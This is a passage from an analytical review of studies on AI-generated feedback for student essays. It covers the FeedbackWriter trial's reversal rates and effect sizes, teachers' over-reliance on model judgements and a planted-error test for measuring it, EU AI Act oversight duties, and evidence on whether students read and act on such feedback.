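The figures for reversals are inconsistent. Lu and colleagues also report an average of 2.83 reversals per essay, which comes to about 1,990 over 703 essays, or 8% of the judgements. They do not explain the difference.

Reversals fell from about 4.6 per essay on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer criteria, which is plausible. But the groups had also swapped tools, so different assistants reviewed the suggestions the second time and may have checked them less carefully.

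In interviews, the assistants explained that they used the highlights to locate evidence and saw little point in correcting them once they had made a decision. They corrected the model's judgements more often because they used those to assign scores. Their moving only 11 highlights therefore doesn't show that the model nearly always found the right passage, and a developer who wants to show the highlights to students as evidence can't assume that the assistants have checked them.

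The assistants' edits often made the comments more specific. Some added a quotation or section title to show the student which passage the comment was about. One student had described two goods as "substitutes" when the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", and an assistant added the question "What kind of substitutes are they?" to the model's hint. Without that question, the student might have thought the essay already met the criterion. Assistants also shortened comments and replaced several small ones with one broader comment when a student had misunderstood a whole concept.

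### Why kept judgements are weak evidence of accuracy

Lu and colleagues cite the 88.7% as support for the model's accuracy. But the assistants could see the model's judgement while making their own, and they could keep it by doing nothing. The logs do not show whether an assistant who kept the model's judgement had checked the essay.

The same reversal rate can also go with very different numbers of errors. This invented table shows three possibilities for 1,000 judgements:

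| Model's errors | Errors reversed | Correct judgements reversed | Total reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 113 | 0 | 113 | 0 |
| 154 | 100 | 13 | 113 | 67 |
| 250 | 113 | 0 | 113 | 137 |

An expert's separate marking of 60 randomly chosen essays is better evidence. The expert judged each essay on 35 criteria, making 2,100 judgements in more than 13 hours. GPT-4o's judgements matched 84.6% of them. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched only slightly more, at 85.8% and 85.7%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unclear criteria or the expert's own mistakes, but one expert's marks can't show how much.

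If the expert was right, GPT-4o made about five errors per essay. The assistants reversed three or four judgements per essay, so even if every reversal was correct, they left one or two errors uncorrected. The comparison is rough because the expert marked only a sample of the essays and may have been stricter than the assistants.

The assistants described the model as generally too strict, and they preferred this to leniency. They can look for a point that the model marks as missing, but if the model marks it as present, one assistant explained, "I might skip over something."

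The expert's results suggest that lenient errors were more common than the assistants realised. Drafts scored about 58% on average, so suppose 580 of every 1,000 criteria were met. If GPT-4o's recall of 85.6% refers to those criteria, it missed 84 of the 580. It made 154 errors per 1,000 criteria in total, so the other 70 would be criteria it wrongly counted as met. This estimate depends on the assumed 58%, but it fits the assistants' account of which errors are harder to notice.

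### Better revisions, but no clear gain in learning

Students who received AI-mediated feedback wrote better revisions. Their average score rose from 47% to 69%, while the average for students whose assistants had no suggestions rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate the advantage at 5 percentage points, or about two more criteria met (Cohen's d = 0.50).

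The day after the revisions were due, students could take an optional extra-credit quiz on the same concepts. Those who had received AI-mediated feedback averaged 59% and the others 56%. However, more of the others' scores came from the second quiz, which was much harder, and that alone accounts for a gap of about 3 points. The adjusted difference was close to zero (−0.7 points, p = 0.31).

This adjustment included the quality of the revision, so it could hide any learning that came from revising better. But a revision score 5 points higher was associated with a quiz score less than half a point higher, so any hidden benefit would be tiny. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising an essay gives students only one chance to practise each concept, and that more practice might produce a measurable gain.

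The assistants also spent about as long on each essay with the suggestions as without them, although in interviews they said the suggestions saved time. They wrote more comments in that time. First drafts averaged 10.5 comments with the suggestions and 6.6 without on the first assignment, and 15.1 and 7.5 on the second.

### How large the effect was

Lu and colleagues do not give the formula behind the d of 0.50, and the other figures they report point to a smaller effect:

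| Calculation | d |
|---|---|
| Difference in average gains (0.23 − 0.17), divided by their standard deviation (0.16) | 0.38 |
| Difference in final scores (0.69 − 0.67), divided by their standard deviation (0.17) | 0.12 |
| Adjusted difference (0.05), divided by the standard deviation of final scores (0.17) | 0.29 |

The students with AI-mediated feedback started 3 points lower, so the difference in final scores understates the effect. The difference in gains probably overstates it a little, because students with weaker first drafts tend to improve more.

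Dividing the adjusted difference by 0.10 is one way to get 0.50. The 0.10 could be the standard deviation that remains after the statistical model accounts for differences between students, assistants and first drafts. If so, the 0.50 is not comparable with an effect measured against the full spread of scores, and describing it as a move from the 50th to the 70th percentile overstates the effect. A d of 0.29 would move a student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile, and a d of 0.38 to about the 65th.

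The published results table also lists an effect of 4.87 for the second assignment on a scale from 0 to 1, which must be a misprint. A later table lists it as 0.13. Releasing the data or the code would show how the researchers calculated d.

### What could explain the better revisions

Lu and colleagues assigned the 11 assistants together with their sections, although the paper describes students as randomly assigned. Students had chosen their sections by meeting time and available places. The two groups had similar earlier exam scores, and the swap helped because each assistant and student experienced both conditions.

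An assistant who benefits unusually from the suggestions affects about 32 students at once. The statistical model allows for some assistants' students scoring higher overall, but not for the suggestions helping some assistants more than others, so the result is probably less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. A stricter analysis would calculate the effect for each assistant and test whether the 11 effects are consistently positive.

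A more serious concern is that the researchers scored the revisions with GPT-4o, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If the procedure wrongly marks a criterion as missing because it does not recognise the student's wording, the assistant passes on the hint and the student may add the expected term. The procedure then counts the criterion as met, and the score rises although the economics is no better. An assistant without suggestions would have been less likely to prompt that change.

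Lu and colleagues give several reasons for their choice. The assistants' marks on first drafts were provisional and varied a lot between assistants, and having one person mark every essay was impractical. They add that a model's bias towards its own writing is strongest when it rates model-written text, whereas students wrote these essays and the comments did not contain the answers. They also cite the expert's check.

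These replies make a large bias less likely but do not rule it out. The expert's check measures how accurate the scoring was on average, but not whether its errors favoured the students with AI-mediated feedback. To test this independently, people could mark revisions from both conditions without knowing which was which. By a standard calculation, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 180 revisions per condition, or roughly 80 hours of marking at the expert's pace. The test would need more revisions if students in the same section tend to score alike, and fewer if the analysis uses their first drafts to reduce the variation.

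The trial also can't show which part of the help mattered. Feedback averaged 286 words per essay with the suggestions and 157 without them, so students may have revised more because they had more comments to act on. But the longer feedback addressed only about one more criterion per essay (19.5% of the criteria, compared with 16.5% without suggestions).

Lu and colleagues found that revisions were better when assistants had inserted more of the model's hints, but the link was weak (p = 0.027). The researchers did not control how many hints an assistant inserted, and assistants who used more may have been more thorough in other ways.

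The layout may also have helped. FeedbackWriter put a box for every criterion beside the essay, which one assistant said made it harder to miss any, while the assistants without suggestions had to consult the spreadsheet. A third group with the boxes but no suggestions would show how much of the benefit came from the layout. A fourth, whose students received the model's comments directly, would show what the assistants' review added. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this last option.

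### Marking without seeing the model's judgement

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of mathematical proofs, avoided one of these problems because the assistants marked without any suggestions. It used 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini marked each answer independently. The system produced two sets of marks and comments, and another copy of o3-mini chose the better ones. The table shows how often each pair of markers chose the same rubric item.

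| Pair | Quality of the solution | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistants | 87% | 95% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 67% | 82% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 63% | 79% |

The gap was widest on the last part of the question, where the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of the solutions but each agreed with the model on only 33%. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor.

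These agreement rates are well below the rate in FeedbackWriter, where assistants kept 88.7% of the model's judgements. Part of the gap could be because the assistants saw the model's judgement first, but the studies also differ in subjects, models and rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

Mahinpei and colleagues then had 13 other assistants rank the comments without knowing who had written them, with the option of writing their own. When both human markers had commented, the model's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option. But it came last in 23, so the assistants tended to either like or dislike it. When neither human marker had commented, the assistants preferred to write their own comment in 60 of 112 cases. Many of these solutions needed little feedback, and the assistants found the model's comments too long.

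Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a tool should separate marking from commenting, since the model was more useful for commenting. This is hard in a system like FeedbackWriter, where the judgement determines whether the model drafts praise or a hint. The teacher would have to settle the judgement before the model writes anything.

### Markly in Singapore's schools

*New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, which Singapore's education ministry has made available to geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges. Some secondary schools are also trying it for English, history and social studies. According to the ministry, teachers review, edit or reject Markly's suggestions before students see any feedback, and remain responsible for all of it.

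Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could imitate his style. His students then wrote six drafts of a social media post in about two weeks. He estimates that marking six rounds by hand would have taken almost a term. Markly can also give grades, but he does not use them because he wants students to concentrate on the comments.

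The ministry has not yet assessed the pilot, and Tushara gives no figures for the tool's accuracy or for how often teachers change its suggestions. Ghazali's estimate of the time saved is one teacher's impression. FeedbackWriter's assistants also believed they were saving time, but their logs did not show it. Markly may be faster because the teacher checks each comment less closely or because the tasks are shorter. The ministry could find out by recording how long teachers spend reviewing each draft.

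A possible drawback of imitating a teacher's style is that students may assume the teacher has considered every comment personally. Ghazali says the comments read as if he were talking to his students directly. One of them, Chloe Loh, still values his own explanations. She finds some of the tool's terms complicated and says he knows her weak spots.

### Over-reliance and how to detect it

Over-reliance means accepting a suggestion without checking it enough to notice that it is wrong. Even careful people can do this. Lu and colleagues cite older research that found that people supervising an automatic system lose track of what is happening and struggle to step in when it fails.

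The workload makes this more likely. Each FeedbackWriter assistant had about 32 students, so one round of drafts involved about 1,100 judgements. At the expert's pace, making all of them independently would take seven hours. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, similarly estimates that an instructor with 50 essays of 1,500 words would get through 85,000 words by reading each essay once and writing 200 words of feedback on it. Copeland warns that if instructors barely engage with the drafts, students lose access to the expertise they came to university for.

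In interviews, the FeedbackWriter assistants said that they made their own judgements first and treated the model as a second opinion. That may be true, but people can be influenced by a suggestion without realising it, and the number of reversals can't show whether this happened either.

A more direct test is to plant errors:

1. Two experts mark a set of essays without seeing the model's judgements, and the researchers keep the criteria on which the experts agree.
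2. The researchers reverse the judgement on a small random share of these criteria, and change the highlights and suggested comments to match. Half of the planted errors should be too strict and half too lenient.
3. Teachers review the essays as usual, and the researchers count how many planted errors they correct.
4. The researchers restore the correct judgements before any feedback goes to students.

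If teachers correct 140 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about six points. The researchers should report lenient and strict errors separately, because the assistants' comments suggest they would miss more of the lenient ones.

The test also needs a comparison group of teachers who see no suggestions, because they make mistakes too. If these teachers judge 85% of the criteria correctly, and teachers who see the planted errors judge 70% of the same criteria correctly, the wrong suggestions have lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points.

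Teachers should know in advance that the system may contain planted errors. This will probably make them more careful than usual, so the test may overstate how carefully they usually review.

A school can run a simpler check during normal marking by hiding the model's judgement on a random tenth of the criteria until the teacher has recorded their own. If teachers agree with the model on 89% of the criteria when they can see its judgement and on 80% when they can't, seeing it changes about 9% of their decisions. The school would still need an expert's marks to tell whether those changes are improvements. This check could have helped show why reversals fell so sharply on the second assignment in the FeedbackWriter trial.

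### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk. The Act also covers evaluation used to steer a student's learning, so a program that judges drafts may be high-risk even if it never gives a final grade.

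A teacher's review does not automatically exempt a system. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a person's assessment and don't materially influence the result. A provider that claims this exemption must document its reasons, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that duty. The exemption would probably be hard to claim for a system like FeedbackWriter, because the assistants kept nearly nine in ten of its judgements and used them to assign scores.

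For high-risk systems, three articles of the Act matter most here:

- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- **Article 26** requires the school or university to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell students if the system helps to make decisions about them.
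- **Article 86** gives people a right to a clear explanation when a decision based on the system's output affects them significantly. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The date moved partly because the technical standards were late. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on schools before the new date.

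The amendments also softened a duty that applies to AI systems generally. Schools that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now must take measures to support that understanding.

The Act sets no minimum share of a model's mistakes that a teacher must catch. A school could follow Article 14 by warning teachers about over-reliance and still not know whether they notice wrong judgements. Planting errors in the model's output would measure this.

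To explain a disputed mark, the school needs a record of what the model suggested, what the teacher changed and why the teacher accepted the rest. The model's written reason is not enough, because it may not describe how the model reached its judgement. FeedbackWriter's logs record the suggestions and the changes, but not why the teaching assistant left a judgement unchanged.

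## What students do with the feedback

A comment can be true, well worded and approved by a teacher, and still make no difference. Suppose a teaching assistant asks the student who wrote the almond answer who, apart from shoppers, bears the tax. Researchers could then measure four outcomes:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Liking the feedback | The student finds the question helpful |
| Acting on it | The student adds a sentence about growers |
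| A better draft | The sentence is correct, and the answer now meets criterion B |
| Doing better later without help | A month later, the student considers both buyers and sellers in an essay on a petrol tax |

These outcomes don't always go together. A student can like a comment but change nothing, add a sentence but get the economics wrong, or fix the draft but forget the point by the next essay. *The nature of feedback* (Nelson and Schunn, 2009) uses "performance" for gains on a repeated task, such as a second draft, and "learning" for gains on a new one. It cites research in which feedback without explanations improved performance but not learning. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that FeedbackWriter led to better revisions but no clear gain on a later quiz.

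### Why pointing to the passage should help

*Which Feedback Is More Effective?* (Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential model of feedback that Hattie and Timperley published in 2007. In this model, feedback helps by narrowing the gap between a student's current work and the goal. It should answer three questions: where am I going, how am I doing, and what do I do next? A comment with a criterion, a quotation, a judgement and advice fits this model well. The criterion states the goal, the quotation and judgement show how the student is doing, and the advice gives the next step.

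The model also has four levels of feedback: the task ("You haven't said who else bears the tax"), the process ("For any tax, check both sides of the market"), the student's self-regulation ("How could you check this before you hand in your next essay?") and the student as a person ("You're good at economics"). According to Nelson and Schunn, Hattie and Timperley considered only the process and self-regulation levels effective. A quotation ties a comment to one place in one text, so it probably helps the student more with the current draft than with the petrol essay, unless the comment also states the general rule.

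Cavalcanti and colleagues tested whether writing this theory into a prompt improves a model's feedback. Five teachers rated 450 feedback texts on 30 essays, and their preferences depended on their own knowledge and beliefs about feedback, so no version was best for everyone. The study did not measure how students would use the feedback.

Nelson and Schunn explain why it should matter whether a comment says where the problem is. A writer told that the transitions are weak may check the first few, find nothing wrong and conclude that the reviewer was mistaken, when the weak ones come later. To test this, they studied 24 student-reviewed papers from an American history course, averaging about 1,800 words. They divided the reviews into 1,073 comments and recorded whether a reader could easily find the place that each criticism or suggestion was about. They then compared the first and second drafts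 to see which comments the writers had acted on. For a smaller number of comments, the writers' replies to their reviewers showed whether they had understood the problem.

| The comment included | Understood, with and without it | Acted on, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| The location | 83% and 59% | 55% and 54% |
| A solution | 82% and 68% | 58% and 48% |
| An explanation of the problem | 62% and 79% | 52% and 55% |

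Writers understood comments that gave the problem's location much more often than those that didn't, but acted on both at nearly the same rate. They acted on 69% of the problems they understood and 46% of those they did not. If giving the location raises understanding by 24 percentage points, and understanding raises action by 23, the location should raise action by only about 5.5 points (0.24 × 0.23). Nelson and Schunn doubt that a larger sample would have revealed a meaningful effect, but the margin of error on their one-point difference is at least nine points either way, so an effect of 5.5 points is still possible.

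The study is also correlational, so reviewers who gave locations may have written more clearly or raised problems that were easier to understand. The reviewers were students too, which may be why their explanations seemed to confuse people. A page or paragraph number could also count as a location, so the results are only indirect evidence about quotation. A quotation should add less in a four-sentence answer, where the writer can find the place at once, than in a long paper.

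Including a solution was the only feature clearly linked to action, which is awkward for anyone writing hints that conceal the answer.

### The missing experiment on quotation

No published experiment appears to have given students the same comments with and without the quoted passage, or with and without the name of the criterion. The claim that quotation itself helps students therefore rests on theory, on correlations such as Nelson and Schunn's, and on studies that changed several things at once.

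*iRULER* comes closest to testing how students use feedback that cites criteria. Its 48 participants, university students fluent in English, revised short argumentative essays by learners of English. Within an hour, each participant revised one essay alone, two with feedback from GPT-4.1 and a final one alone. Participants were split into three groups of 16, and each group received a different kind of feedback. A model given the rubric scored the essays out of 100.

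| Feedback | Average gain with feedback | Increase in unaided gain | Helpfulness (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score and a general comment | 16.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Rubric with a score for each criterion | 23.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| The same, with explanations and suggested edits | 30.8 | 9.7 | 2.3 |

The third column shows how much more the participants improved the last essay than the first, both of which they revised without help.

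Comparing the first two groups comes closest to showing what criteria add, but the second group saw the rubric instead of the general comment. The scoring also favoured the second group, because the model scored the essays on the criteria that group had seen. When a model without the rubric scored the same essays, the gap between the two groups shrank from 7.6 points to 3.1. *iRULER* reports no significant difference between them with either scoring method.

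The third group's lead is clearer but harder to interpret, because these participants could ask for an example of a better version and accept the edits one by one, so part of their gain comes from GPT-4.1's writing. Their unaided revisions are better evidence and improved by 5.5 points more than the first group's, although the participants had practised only minutes earlier. Two English tutors scored half of the essays without knowing which feedback the writers had received, and their total scores agreed closely with the model's (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88).

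In interviews, a participant who had received general comments wanted the tool to "target the specific sentence" that needed work. Another, in the rubric group, hardly used the rubric because it was too general. Both remarks suggest that people want feedback tied to specific passages, but they aren't evidence that people revise better with it.

To find out whether quoting the student's work or citing the rubric helps, researchers could randomly assign students to four versions of the same comments: plain, with the quotation, with the criterion, and with both. They would need about 800 students for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. They should collect both the revised draft and a later essay written without feedback.

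### Trials of model feedback

*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early school trial. According to Chen and colleagues, 459 grade 10 students wrote argumentative essays in English, which they were learning as a foreign language. One group received feedback from GPT-3.5 and revised their essays, while the other received only a general instruction to revise.

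Meyer and colleagues report that students who received feedback from GPT-3.5 wrote better revisions than students who received none, but the effect was small (d = 0.19), enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The students with feedback also reported more motivation and more positive emotions. The trial does not show whether they wrote better later. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model might do better. The comparison was also an easy one, because almost any sensible comment should help more than none.

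*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) describes a trial in which feedback from ChatGPT improved the quality of trainee teachers' writing more than feedback by human experts did. The trainees also spent longer on ChatGPT's feedback, wrote longer texts and rated it as more useful and interesting. However, the experts' feedback was static, which suggests that everyone received the same text. If so, the trial shows the value of responding to each person's work, and a teacher who did that might have matched ChatGPT. The trial also could not show which parts of ChatGPT's feedback made the trainees prefer it.

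As that paper's title suggests, feedback can help only the learners who use it. Learners who choose to read feedback may also be more motivated than the rest, so simply comparing the two groups could exaggerate its benefit.

### Feedback that students never open

The largest deployment, described in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026), offered second-year university students automated comments on grammar and wording in a compulsory online English course. The analysis covers 1,899 of the 1,999 students and 20,255 drafts of essays of 200 to 250 words. After submitting a draft, students saw an automatic score and could open a separate screen with comments. Each comment highlighted an error and had two parts, "What's wrong" and "What to do". Students had to make any changes themselves.

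Almost half of the students (49.8%) never opened the comments. The system wrote 144,790 comments, and students viewed 19,470 (13%). On drafts where students viewed any comments, the weakest group viewed an average of 3.3, the largest group 6.6 and a more advanced group 8.0. Weaker writers presumably had more errors to read about, so the students who most needed the comments may have viewed the fewest.

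Low use also lowers the average effect. Students viewed comments on only 14% of the drafts. If comments improved those drafts by d = 0.19, as in the trial by Meyer and colleagues, and did nothing for the rest, the average effect over all the drafts would be about 0.03. A school that makes the tool optional can therefore get a smaller average effect than trials that set aside time for revision.

Having a person write the feedback does not seem to solve the problem of students not revising. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite a large study by Jansen and colleagues (2025) in which many students made no revisions, whether a person or a model wrote the feedback.

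Students could like or dislike each comment, and Coyne and colleagues also compared these reactions with four experienced English teachers' ratings of a sample of 581 comments. The comments came from three systems, all of which began by having GPT-4o correct the draft. One system then filled in templates. The other two had GPT-4o write the comments, one directly from the corrected sentences and the other after software had separated the individual changes.

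| Comments | Explained what was wrong and why | Teachers' overall rating (out of 5) | Likes, as a share of students' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 28% | 3.14 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, directly | 99% | 4.51 | 95% |
| GPT-4o, one change at a time | 98% | 4.36 | 93% |

The teachers rated the templates much lower than the other comments, mainly because most templates did not explain the error, but the students liked them almost as much. The teachers' ratings of individual comments were only weakly related to the students' reactions. The average rating was 4.12 for comments that students liked, 3.83 for those they disliked and 4.04 for those they viewed without reacting, and these differences were not statistically significant.

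Coyne and colleagues conclude that students' reactions and teachers' ratings capture fundamentally different things. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Students reacted to only about 3% of the comments they viewed and disliked just 45, so even a real link with the teachers' ratings would have been hard to detect. The teachers also agreed only moderately with each other about overall quality (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement). A simpler explanation is that students give likes quickly and generously, so likes contain little information.

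Few students complained, but their dislikes are more informative. About half came with a written reason, which was always that the comment was wrong or the highlight was poor. The study can't show what highlighting added, because all three systems highlighted the errors. It also didn't measure whether students acted on the comments or wrote better later.

### Whether students can tell, and whether it matters

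In *Feedback on Feedback* (2025), Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues tested whether students can tell a model's feedback from their teacher's. The 32 participants were training to teach in German elementary schools and had written reflections on a poem. Half received feedback from their teacher and half from Llama 3, which was given ten earlier texts with the teacher's comments as examples. The researchers then told everyone that half the class had received automatic feedback and asked them to guess where theirs came from.

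Ten students were unsure of the feedback's source. Of the 22 who guessed, 13 (59%) were right, which is close to chance. With so few guesses, the true rate could be from about 39% to 77%, so students may have some ability to tell the source. The students who mentioned excessive praise or invented content as clues all identified the source correctly. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite a study of secondary school chemistry in which most students also could not tell whether a teacher had written the feedback alone or with a model.

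Before the students had to guess, the model's feedback was nearly as popular as the teacher's. In their written answers, 63% of those with the model's feedback described it as helpful, compared with 81% of those with the teacher's. The groups were so small that this gap could be chance. In each group, 44% found the feedback motivating. The only clear difference was that 31% complained of repetition in the model's feedback, while nobody did in the teacher's.

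The students became much more negative when the researchers asked them to assume that their feedback was automatic. Some 63% wrote that this would make it less valuable, and 44% missed the teacher's interest or appreciation. Nobody mentioned a positive emotional effect. But this was an imagined situation, and half of the students were in fact judging feedback from their teacher. The researchers also asked how the information changed the students' view, which invites people to report a change. It would be better to tell a random half of the students where their feedback came from, then compare the two groups' ratings and revisions.

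Students' views also depend on the assignment and the class. These students had written about their own attitudes, which may be why they wanted a person to read their work. A student may care less about who wrote a comment on a rubric criterion. Cavalcanti and colleagues describe a study of 108 high school mathematics students in which classes with lower engagement and performance were more likely to prefer a model's feedback to their classmates'. High-performing classes preferred human feedback and were more aware that a model could be wrong.

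Hiding the source of the feedback would be a poor way to protect the ratings, because students who later found out could lose trust in the teacher as well as the tool. Rüdian and colleagues recommend that teachers explain how they use a model and stay involved in the feedback.

### After a false comment

False comments also affect trust. In *LLM-generated Feedback in Real Classes and Beyond*, Jia, Cui and colleagues gave 28 groups of students in a graduate computing course automatic feedback on their project reports. In 28 survey responses, students rated the feedback 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.9 for accuracy. Both the students and the instructor worried that false content could confuse or mislead people. The instructor considered it risky to send the feedback directly to students and preferred to use it as a first draft.

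The students also wanted comments more specific to their projects, but in early tests, pushing the system to be more specific seemed to make it less faithful to the reports. The system used BART, which is now very old, so current models may handle this better.

The survey could not show what students do with a false comment, because the feedback arrived after they handed in their final reports. The best clue comes from Nelson and Schunn, who found that writers acted on 66% of the problems they accepted and 55% (about 12 out of 22) of those they explicitly disputed. They suggest that inexperienced writers may lack the confidence to reject a comment and so act on whatever they understand.

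The numbers are small. Two experts agreed with over 92% of the reviewers' comments, so the writers may have been wise to give in. But giving in would be harmful when the comment is false. For example, a student who has already mentioned oat milk might add a needless second sentence about it after being told "You never mention oat milk".

A student who finds one false comment may ignore all the later ones, including the true ones. Coyne and colleagues recorded which comments each student viewed, so they could check whether students who had reported an error kept opening the feedback. With only about 20 error reports, the answer would be rough.

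### A trial in which AI lowered motivation

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth) reports a randomised trial in a chain of private schools in Turkey, where some teachers were given an AI tool and the others taught as usual. The trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, with ten weeks of use in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*).

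Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Exam results did not change on average, but Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that they fell by 0.13 standard deviations among students of weaker teachers. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measures the effect of providing this tool, not the effect of using AI versus not using it.

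The result has little direct bearing on feedback. Kirschner reports that about two thirds of the teachers' conversations with the tool were requests for teaching materials, such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The typical conversation had only two prompts, which suggests that the teachers seldom refined what they got. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say what lowered motivation.

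Sungu suspects that the materials lowered motivation because they lacked the teacher's personal voice. If so, a model's feedback could do the same, since the trainee teachers in Germany also felt the lack of their teacher's interest when they imagined that a model had written their comments. A teacher who accepts a model's comments unchanged would then be more likely to lower motivation than one who adapts them to the student.

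Meyer and colleagues found that a model's feedback raised motivation, but their comparison group received no feedback at all. The Turkish students in the trial would otherwise have had whatever their teachers prepared. A model's comments may well motivate students who would otherwise get none, and discourage those who would otherwise hear from their teacher.
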